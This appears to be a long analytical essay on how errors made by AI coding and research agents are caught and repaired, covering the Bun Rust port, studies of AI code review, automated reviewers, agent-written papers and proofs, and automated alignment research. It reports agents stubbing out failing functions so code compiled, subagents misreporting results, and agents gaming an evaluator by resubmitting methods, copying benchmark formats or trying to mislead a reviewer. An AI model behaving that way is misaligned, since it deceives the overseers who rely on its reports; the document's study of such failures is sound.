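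| Phase | What revealed the errors | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the files | Two reviewers compared the code with the Zig original and the guide | Not reported |
| Getting the code to compile | The Rust compiler | About 16,000 errors |
| Starting the program | Crashes when running its basic commands | Not reported |
| Passing the tests on one machine | Failing tests, in batches of about 100 test files | Not reported |
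| Passing the tests on all six platforms | Failing tests | 972 test files, down to 23 in two days |

During the translation, Sumner forbade agents to run the compiler because it was slow. In the second phase, the system divided the compiler's errors among the agents to fix. This is a more extreme case of postponed repair than Cursor's. The delay disturbed no one because the agents worked on a separate branch that no user depended on. Nothing reached the main version of Bun until every test had passed on every platform.

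The procedure needed fixes during the translation. A few minutes in, agents began undoing each other's work with commands that affected the whole repository. Later, when told to make everything compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification. Both habits stopped within hours. Before merging, he also checked that the tests were actually running and that nobody had skipped any.

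Model use up to the merge would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. His figure leaves out his own time and the years of work on the tests, without which the agents would have had far less to guide them.

### Defects that surfaced after the port

Two months after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, faults that the old version didn't have, and all 19 had been repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the program performed a necessary update inside an internal check. Zig runs such a check in every version of the program, but Rust leaves this kind out of the version that users receive, so the update ran only in the developers' version.

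Another regression began as a placeholder. The Zig program reserved space for file names in blocks of up to 2,048. An agent translating the code used 64 instead and left a comment that a later phase should supply the real value, but none did. The limit on file names fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The agent had recorded the problem correctly, but nobody was responsible for acting on the comment, and the tests evidently contained no project large enough to expose the problem.

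Some faults didn't affect what the tests measured. Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" when the compiler can't verify how it uses memory, and everything outside those blocks is supposed to be safe. Within days of the merge, according to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a summary of a Hacker News discussion, a user reported a function that was labelled safe but could leave the program pointing at memory it no longer owned. The proposed fix was to label the function unsafe, which would warn programmers but leave the danger in place. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI agents produced a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and found more functions wrongly labelled safe. It proposed correcting those functions first. Two agents had classified the code independently, and a third settled their disagreements by checking the code.

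Sumner also lists improvements. The new version fixed 128 bugs that he could still reproduce in the last Zig version. In one test, building the same project 2,000 times used 609 megabytes of memory, down from 6,745. Prisma, a company that uses Bun in a commercial service, also measured lower memory use with its own script. The Zig version passed 900 mebibytes after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version stayed near 118 over 4,096 rounds. A database fault that had reliably frozen Prisma's connections also didn't recur in its tests.

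The 19 bugs can't simply be subtracted from the 128, because the 128 came to light over years of use, while the 19 were found in two months in a version that hadn't yet had its full release. Claude Code had used the port since June, as Willison (2026) confirmed by inspecting the program, so the port was on a great many computers. But Claude Code uses only some of Bun's features.

More regressions appeared once the Rust version became the standard. The September release notes, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026), list at least 13 regressions in the previous version. One made some network requests time out too early, and another broke a command for deleting folders. The notes don't link the regressions to the port, and they may have other causes, since the Bun 1.4 release notes also list many new features and more than 2,900 fixed issues.

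In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig and has fallen out with Sumner, criticizes the reliance on tests. He asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the test suite could catch everything in a million new lines. He is right about situations the tests don't cover, as the placeholder shows. But for a translation, the tests only need to show that the new program does what the old one did, which they can do even if both share some bugs. Kelley also calls the code unreviewed. Two agents reviewed every line and Sumner read a good deal of it, but no person read it all.

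The defects that escaped were ones the tests couldn't find, as Melliar-Smith's warning about recovery blocks would suggest. Bun's team has since run 11 rounds of security review with an AI tool. It now also feeds altered inputs around the clock to Bun's parsers, which read code and data files. This testing had led to about 15 proposed fixes after 100 billion runs.

### Checking every change or repairing later

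The three systems postponed repair to different points, and they had different evidence to work with.

| | Cursor's browser | OpenAI's product | Port of Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| When agents fix errors | After they enter the shared code | During review, then in regular sweeps | On a separate branch, before the merge |
| Evidence of an error | Compiler, web standards, screenshots | Agent reviewers, linters, tests, the running product, users | Zig original, compiler, test suite |
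| Cost of an error before repair | Broken code for other agents | Trouble for employees and testers; copies of bad code | Computing time before the merge; crashes for users after release |
| Most useful missing figure | Number of errors over time | Errors that reviewers catch, miss and introduce | Errors that reviewers caught before the tests ran |

Whether to check a change before it goes in depends on what the check costs and what it saves. Let c be the cost of checking one change, including the time others spend waiting, p the chance that the check finds an error, and L the extra cost of repairing that error later. The check is worth having if

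pL > c

If a check costs $2 and finds an error in 5% of changes, it pays for itself when a late repair costs at least $40 more than an early one. At Cursor, checks kept hundreds of agents waiting, and late repairs took little extra work because another agent could fix a typo a few commits later. After a release of Bun, remaining errors can cause crashes on other people's computers, so an expensive check can be worthwhile.

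The same project can therefore need both policies. Sumner let thousands of errors accumulate on the branch but allowed none that the tests could detect into the main version. Lin's proposed green branch would make the same distinction. The chemicals supplier's agents could pass each other draft offers containing errors, as long as the offer was checked against the contract before it was emailed to the customer. That check would be harder to build than Sumner's, because no older program already produces the right price for each contract.

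All three builders also put a lot of work into preventing errors, so their reports don't show that repair matters more than a low error rate. Lin changed models because the new ones followed instructions more precisely, and he found that a firm rule such as "no partial implementations" worked better than a reminder to finish. When Codex fails at a task, Lopopolo's engineers ask what tool or information it lacks and have Codex add it to the repository. Sumner made it a principle to fix the process that wrote the code instead of fixing the code by hand. A single change to his instructions stopped agents from writing empty functions, which the reviewers would otherwise have had to catch one by one.

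## Field records from organisations that use coding agents

The builders in the previous section each described one project and had nothing to compare it with. Other companies have used coding agents long enough for researchers to compare the same developers before and after they adopted them. Nobody planted errors in this work, so the records show how much of it people and programs checked, but give only indirect evidence of how many errors went undetected.

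Most of these records count pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase that others can inspect before someone merges them.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and did not limit their use. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

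The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The main confounder is that developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. Early adopters were already much more productive than their coworkers. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5 at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

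The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The company handled the extra reviews mostly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one other person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
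| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 in April 2026. Roughly 65 of those 310 received a written comment from a human reviewer, up from 39 of the earlier 100, so the number rose even though the share fell. The number that no other person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

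Waiting times rose and then fell. At the peak, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than 66 hours from first commit to merge. For those with written human comments, the figure was 63 hours before the surge, 114 at the peak and still about 73 in 2026. The company reduced its overall times by sending a smaller share of its work through this slower kind of review.

### Why the revert rate can stay flat

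The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that many defects don't lead to a revert.

An escaped error, here a fault in merged code, leads to a revert only if someone notices it and chooses to undo the whole change instead of patching it. So

revert rate = share of changes with a fault × chance that someone notices it × chance that they revert the change

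Suppose 10% of merged changes contain a fault, developers notice 40% of the faults, and they revert half of the changes in which they notice one. The revert rate is then 2%. If the share of faulty changes doubled to 20% and developers noticed only 20% of the faults, the revert rate would still be 2%, but the share of changes with an unnoticed fault would rise from 6% to 16%. Developers at this company may well have become less likely to notice faults, since they commented on a smaller share of the code.

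Even if the share of faulty changes stayed the same, three times as many changes would contain three times as many faults, and the company would have to repair three times as many to keep its backlog from growing. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers made an estimated 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. They may have been repairing old faults they had never had time for, or the new code may have needed more repairs. He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker that could settle this.

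An indirect test checked whether developers returned more often to fix AI-written changes, as they should if those changes contained more faults. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general. The test covers only fixes by the same person within two weeks, so it would miss a fault that a customer reports a month later.

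In the same paper, AI-written pull requests were 6.7 points less likely to be reverts after the June 2025 announcement. This shows that people were less likely to use AI to write a revert, not that they reverted AI-written changes less often.

The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%. Since developers also opened twice as many, the number of unmerged pull requests per developer rose from about two a month to almost seven. Some of these may contain errors that reviewers caught, while others may be abandoned experiments or changes that were still open when the data ended.

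### Whether review explains the gap between code and releases

If review delays the extra work, less of it should reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined this with data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers a year earlier, and measured the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. With three generations of tools combined, developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases (published versions of a program).

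The main confounder is that developers may adopt a new tool just as a busy period begins. To gauge this effect, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI. Commits by Docker adopters were 23% higher in the long run, compared with 109% higher for developers who adopted supervised coding agents, so timing probably doesn't explain most of the increase among agent adopters.

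Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between code and releases to human bottlenecks, including review. Their figures allow a partial test, because reviewers see a pull request only after a developer opens it. The table shows the increase at each step for autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, and for agents that a developer supervises.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
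|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

With autocomplete, almost the whole decline happens before a pull request is opened. Developers opened 11% more pull requests and published 10% more releases, so a queue of unreviewed pull requests can explain almost none of the decline. With supervised agents, the increase falls from 65% for pull requests to 20% for releases, so review could explain more of the decline. But merging, testing and deciding when to publish also happen between those two points. Each release also counts as one regardless of its size, so a team that publishes once a month will have 12 releases a year even if each contains twice as many changes.

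Some of the early decline could also come from developers inspecting an agent's code before they open a pull request. Some may come from agents writing longer code for the same task. None of the six outcomes measures review time, so the study can't separate these explanations.

Demirer and colleagues also fitted a model of how much of an increase at one step reaches the next. Suppose the output of one step grows by a factor A, while human effort at the next step stays the same. With their best-fitting values, the output of the next step grows by a factor of

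1/∛(0.75/A³ + 0.25)

In the model, doubling one step's output raises the next step's by 43%, and unlimited output raises it by only 59%. From the measured increase in lines of code, the model predicts that autocomplete increases releases by 9%, close to the measured 10%. But it uses the same values for every step, so its good fit can't show which step is the bottleneck.

At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after accounting for size. The number of merged pull requests per engineer still rose 2.3-fold, because more of them were merged without a person's comments.

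### Changes that no second person reviews

Estimates of the share of agents' changes that are merged without review by another person range from almost none to about four in five. Much of the difference comes from how researchers count.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that, in the open-source projects it covers, 79.0% of merged pull requests written by people working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. The figure was 87% for contributors with no established share in writing the code and 61% for those with the largest share. One would expect the opposite, since outsiders know the code less well.

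*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculates the share of pull requests merged without review in each project, then takes the median across projects. That median was close to 0%, both for pull requests written by agents and for those written by people. A median near 0% is compatible with a high share across all projects combined. Suppose nine projects each merge ten changes and review them all, while a tenth merges 910 and reviews none. Then 91% of all changes have no review, but the median project reviews everything.

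In projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged that way, as were 41% of their code restructurings and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the share ranged from 8% to 14% depending on the type. *3100 Opinions* suggests that projects decide what to review by perceived risk. But tests may be riskier than they look, because a test that checks too little can let errors through in every later change.

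*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) follows 224 organisations with AI projects from early 2024, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. AI-written changes typically received formal human review less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific people rather than from AI use. Among "fleet operators", presumably developers who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, but only to about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. The main confounder is hidden AI use. The study could trace AI in 17% of pull requests by the end, so the group without AI probably contains many changes that agents helped to write.

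None of these figures measures how much code went entirely unread. A reviewer may have approved the agent's work without comment and without reading it, but the developer who assigned the task may still have read it carefully.

Speed and merge rates are also hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all the agents it examined were merged faster on average than people's, the opposite of the delay at He and colleagues' company. It suggests that developers may give simpler tasks to Codex, the fastest of the agents. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics had the most influence on whether a pull request was merged. An agent's low merge rate may therefore partly reflect who uses it.

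### Automated reviewers in use

If AI reviewers replace people, it matters how many errors they catch. Two companies have published figures on their own systems, and one of them, Anthropic, also sells its reviewer.

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the reviewer at Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure. A review has four steps.

1. A program estimates the risk of a change from its size and the files it affects. A change of up to ten lines usually gets one reviewer, while a large or security-related change gets the full set.
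2. Up to seven specialist agents check for problems in areas such as security, performance and documentation. Their instructions also list what they should ignore, such as theoretical risks that require unlikely conditions.
3. A coordinating agent removes duplicates and doubtful findings, reading the source code itself when it is unsure.
4. The coordinator posts a single comment. It blocks the merge if it finds a critical problem or a risk to the running service, but approves a change with only minor warnings.

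The coordinator ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and the specialists ran on smaller or cheaper models. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which several agents look for bugs in parallel and then check each other's findings to remove false alarms. A person handles approval.

| Self-reported figure | Cloudflare | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 48,095 proposed changes, 10 March to 9 April 2026 | Nearly every pull request, over several months |
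| Cost per review | $1.19 on average | Generally $15–25 |
| Time per review | 3 minutes 39 seconds (median) | About 20 minutes (average) |
| Findings | 1.2 per review | 0.5 on small changes, 7.5 on large ones |
| Closest figure to a false alarm rate | People overrode the reviewer on 0.6% of changes | Engineers marked under 1% of findings as incorrect |
| Share of findings acted on | Not reported | Not reported |
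| Defects found later in reviewed code | Not reported | Not reported |

Cloudflare's engineers can override the reviewer by writing "break glass", and they did so 288 times, or for 0.6% of changes. This is not a false alarm rate, because the reviewer approved most changes and those needed no override. The reviewer listed 7,425 critical findings. If each had blocked a different change, engineers would have overridden about 4% of the blocks. The true share could be higher, because every new review of a change repeats any unfixed findings. An override also doesn't necessarily indicate a false alarm, since engineers may override a correct finding to get an urgent repair out.

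The system records which findings developers have resolved, so Cloudflare could probably estimate how many they acted on. It would have to exclude findings to which a developer replied "won't fix", because the system also treats those as resolved. At least one of Cloudflare's published claims doesn't match its own data. The post says that 4% of the security reviewer's findings were critical and calls this the highest share of any reviewer, but by the accompanying table the code-quality reviewer's share was 8.6%.

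Anthropic's figure depends on engineers marking wrong findings as incorrect. If 20 of every 100 findings were wrong and engineers marked one in twenty of those, the recorded rate would be 1%. Anthropic also reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the reviewer. The 54% appears to include the reviewer's own comments, so the increase does not show that more errors were repaired. As an example of a repair, the post describes a one-line change that would have broken a service's login system. The reviewer flagged it before the merge, and the engineer said they would not have noticed it.

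The prices are hard to compare without knowing what share of errors each reviewer misses. By the earlier rule for checks, if a review finds an error worth fixing in 5% of changes, a $1.19 review pays for itself when a late repair costs at least $24 more than an early one. For a $20 review that finds errors at the same rate, the difference must be at least $400. Either company could estimate the share its reviewer misses by tracing later defects back to the changes that caused them, or by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer misses.

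Cloudflare says its reviewers struggle with poor choices of architecture, effects on other systems, and bugs that depend on the timing of events. These errors may also take longer to surface after a merge than ordinary coding mistakes.

### Sixteen minutes to a proposed repair

Agents can also repair faults in systems that are already running. *The Path to Autonomous Data Engineering*, an October 2026 post by the data storage and analysis company Snowflake, describes an agent that repairs the company's internal data pipelines. These are programs that move and process data, not chains of agents. When a pipeline fails, the agent reads the logs and code, looks for the cause, tests a fix and opens a pull request. A person decides whether to merge it.

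Snowflake reports that its coding agent opens a pull request an average of under 16 minutes after a failure is detected. Over five months, its team merged hundreds of these pull requests, and the agent improved more than 500 pipelines. The figures are self-reported, and Snowflake's post gives no repair time from before the agent was introduced.

The 16 minutes are only part of the repair time. Suppose a pipeline fails at 2:00 a.m., a monitor detects the failure at 2:05, the agent proposes a fix at 2:21, and an engineer merges it at 9:00. The repair takes seven hours. A faster agent could save at most 16 minutes of that, while an engineer on call could save more than six hours.

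The most important missing figure is the share of fixes that were right. Snowflake doesn't report how many fixes the agent proposed, so readers can't tell whether engineers merged most of them. Even a merged fix can be wrong. If the chemicals supplier's data pipeline stops because a contract has no unit in the quantity field, an agent might fill in "kg" wherever the unit is missing. That would restart the pipeline and stop the alarm, but a customer who ordered in pounds would get the wrong price.

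## Expert checks of research done by agents

Agents that write code can run it against tests, but no test suite can show whether an agent has answered a research question well. A specialist has to read and judge the work, which is slow, and specialists don't always agree. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject.

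### Two research projects that experts rejected

That figure comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), who wanted a more dependable verdict than ordinary peer review. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to an AI model for tables have changed in character. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

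Each project had a main agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, which could start subagents for parts of the work. The main agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate budget for computing. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The authors gave these papers scores of 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") on a six-point scale.

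The agents' most serious errors were in choosing evidence and drawing conclusions from it. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The personas agent had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours but stopped exploring after five, when the first method showed some basic positive results. Its tests used a small set of hand-picked personality traits.

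Most of these errors met a check that could have stopped them, or could have met one.

| Error | Available check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents misreported results (five known cases) | The main agent, which had instructions to double-check them | Corrected every time |
| Faulty statistics seemed to reverse a finding | The main agent's spot check | Corrected |
| Agents settled on an approach too early | A ban on writing the paper in the first 48 hours, which a subagent could lift | Not prevented |
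| Unsuitable data and overly broad conclusions | AI reviewers | Detected but not repaired |
| Papers ran past the nine-page limit | A page count | Not corrected |

The agents repaired errors they could settle by checking a record, such as a subagent's claim about an experiment, which can be compared with the output files. They did not fix the problem of unsuitable data, although the AI reviewers objected to it. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and a conference review form, made almost the same criticism as Nguyen, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't rule out a better one. It never recommended acceptance. In the project on tables, each of the ten rounds of review and revision ended in a "weak reject".

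Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again with better data, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviews had listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Both agents also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

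Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The results therefore don't show that the reviewers were good and only the repair was bad. Measuring the reviewers' harm rate would require testing them on good papers too.

Two cases prove little about how often agents fail. If agents could write an acceptable paper on half of all such questions, two rejections in a row would happen a quarter of the time. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement of AI is imminent, a view that could have affected the study's design.

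They repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent improved on the earlier work by finding a real-world dataset, but it again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no new contribution. It spent its full $3,000 in just over two days, so unspent money can't fully explain the earlier failures.

### Agents that write, check and revise proofs

Expert checks give clearer results in mathematics, because a proof either establishes its claim or has a gap. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, divides the work into three roles.

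1. A generator writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language.
2. A verifier looks for flaws in it.
3. A reviser corrects the proof, and the verifier examines it again.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* adds that Aletheia can search the web to confirm that a theorem it cites exists, and can check complicated expressions with outside software. These checks use evidence from outside the model, but the verifier must still judge whether the argument as a whole is sound.

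Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Aletheia wrote one research paper without human intervention and solved four open questions among 700 that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed. According to the newsletter article *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, Aletheia claimed solutions to 212 of the 700 problems, and mathematicians could reach a clear verdict on 200. They found 137 wrong. Another 50 were technically correct, but only under a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended. The other 13, about one in 15 of the answers with a clear verdict, solved the intended problem, though most of those problems had already been solved.

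Other tests gave much higher shares. In First Proof, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their current research. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports the outcomes for Aletheia and an internal OpenAI model. *QED* (2026) describes another system with separate agents for writing and checking proofs, tested on 18 research projects.

| System and test | Outputs that experts judged | Outputs they accepted |
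|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | 200 | 13 as intended (6.5%), or 63 under any reading (31.5%) |
| Aletheia, First Proof | Attempts at 10 problems | 6, each by a majority of assessors |
| OpenAI's internal model, First Proof | Attempts at 10 problems | About 5 |
| QED with GPT-5.5, research projects | 17 that its verifier had accepted | 17 |

These shares depend on how hard the problems are as well as on how good the verifier is, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If half of 1,000 proofs are correct, it accepts 450 correct proofs and 50 wrong ones, so 90% of the proofs that reach the experts are correct. If only 5% are correct, it accepts 45 correct proofs and 95 wrong ones, so only 32% of the proofs that reach the experts are correct. A team that tests its verifier on textbook exercises could therefore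 overestimate how many of the proofs it accepts will be correct on open problems.

QED's strict verifier accepted only 17 of 214 proofs, so the experts didn't have to read the other 197. The experts found no errors in the 17, but the true share of wrong proofs among those the verifier accepts could still be as high as about 16% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The count also doesn't show how many correct proofs the verifier rejected.

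*QED* separates the prover from the verifier because a verifier that shares the prover's context tends to reason in circles. Sumner withheld the writers' reasoning from his code reviewers in the port of Bun for a similar reason. Models also tend to work on the easy steps of a proof and skip the hardest, so QED requires the prover to mark the key original step, and the verifier enforces this. The verifier therefore has a specific step to examine, unlike the reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment.

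### Proofs that a computer checks

A verifier that reads ordinary language can be persuaded to accept a bad argument. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes that risk because its kernel, a small conventional program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The proof must first be translated into Lean, which agents can now do. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini wrote a proof and Claude Code translated it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. An agent can keep revising its translation until the kernel accepts it, much as the agents in the port of Bun worked through the compiler's errors.

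Lean's proof-checking kernel is useful even when a single model does everything else. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an early version of its model Astra, each with a proof in Lean. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, helped people write them up and then translated them into Lean. A second copy of Astra reading the proofs might have missed the same gaps as the first, but the kernel shares no training with either copy.

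OpenAI's next release was much larger and only partly checked in this way. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warns some of the rest could contain problems and promises quick fixes.

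OpenAI began making repairs almost at once. On 7 October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, some to repair proofs and some to correct arguments or clarify conditions. Lean's kernel would reject a step broken by a sign error, which a person could easily miss. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this isn't an error rate, since experts had hardly begun to read the rest. It would be more informative to know how many of the 17 had Lean versions, but Techno-Science doesn't report this.

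OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written math papers doesn't show what share of the model's results experts accepted. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant. The independent mathematicians who advised on the release haven't endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The release also isn't evidence for pipelines with reviewing agents, because OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat that claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model.

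### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't tell whether the statement is the one that mathematicians care about. Take the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy

x³ + y³ = z³

The statement that no positive integers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ is a case of Fermat's Last Theorem and has been proved. If an agent leaves out the word "positive" when translating it into Lean, the kernel will accept a one-line disproof, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Every step of the disproof is valid, and the error is in the translation. Similarly, every step of the supplier's €30,000 calculation was valid after the first agent misread the unit.

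Aletheia's 50 technically correct answers show that this is a practical problem, although those proofs were in ordinary language. A formal check wouldn't have made any of them answer the intended question. An expert still has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the original problem, which usually takes far less reading than the proof. In the 10,000-line example, the expert could leave nearly all the lines to the kernel if the statement and definitions were right. Lean also can't establish that a result is new or important.

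### Automated researchers with a hidden test

Research on AI systems has no equivalent of Lean, but answers to some of its questions can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to mitigate ten unwanted behaviours of language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that failed in Kirgis and colleagues' main experiment.

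For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes and submitted the trained model to a separate evaluator. The evaluator scored it on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each:

closed fraction = (score − original score)/(perfect score − original score)

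The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that achieves 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 0, so agents couldn't score well by neglecting one benchmark. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents could still have tailored their methods to these benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden from them for each behaviour. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than no training in almost every comparison under Petri, a tool that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement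 didn't carry over.

How independent these checks were varies.

| Check | What carried it out | Link to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Visible benchmarks | Separate evaluator | Agents knew the names and scores, but received no test questions |
| Hidden benchmark | Separate evaluator, with the data locked away by the operating system | Agents never learned which benchmark it was, but the researchers used it to select methods for further tests |
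| Petri | Simulated conversations | Nobody used its scores to select methods in the main experiment |
| Approval of training code | Claude Opus 4.8 | The same model as the agents |
| Search for cheating afterwards | An AI monitor, with Claude Opus 4.8 confirming each case | The same model in the final step |

The weakest part is the code review. Agents could search the web and knew which public benchmarks they had to improve on, so the ban on training with benchmark data depended heavily on a reviewer that ran on the same model. The later search flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, some in more than one way. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten cases involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. These figures include only the cases that the monitors detected.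 The hidden benchmark and Petri are better evidence because they would expose a method that only imitates the visible tests, even if the reviewer had approved it.

The comparison with people is less convincing. The agents' best method beat the best idea from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours for which the researchers had proposed ideas. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so benefited partly from luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

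In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the larger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on Petri, close to the released model's 72%. The agent was optimising the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

### When a later agent can repair research

Claude Opus 4.8 improved its results steadily in one study but failed to rescue two papers in the other. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the difference in feedback is a likely one. Chen and colleagues' agents received a score after each attempt, so they could tell whether a change had helped, and another attempt took about half an hour of training. The agents writing papers received a list of objections, which they could answer by adding caveats without improving the evidence. A real repair would have required new data and perhaps a new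 idea, with no measurement along the way to show whether the new direction was better.

Plausibility is also a poor guide when the author and the reviewer share a misconception. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research on AI safety could look compelling yet contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. They did not measure this, and unnoticed errors are hard to count. Their warning concerns tasks on which people's judgement is unreliable, so adding a human reviewer might not help. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such tasks.

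In the cases where repair worked, people had already done the part that is hard to check. Chen and colleagues chose the benchmarks, and mathematicians had stated the problems. The agents only had to search, and a program could detect success or at least rule out many failures. If the benchmarks measure the wrong behaviour, more rounds of repair will only fit the model more closely to those benchmarks.

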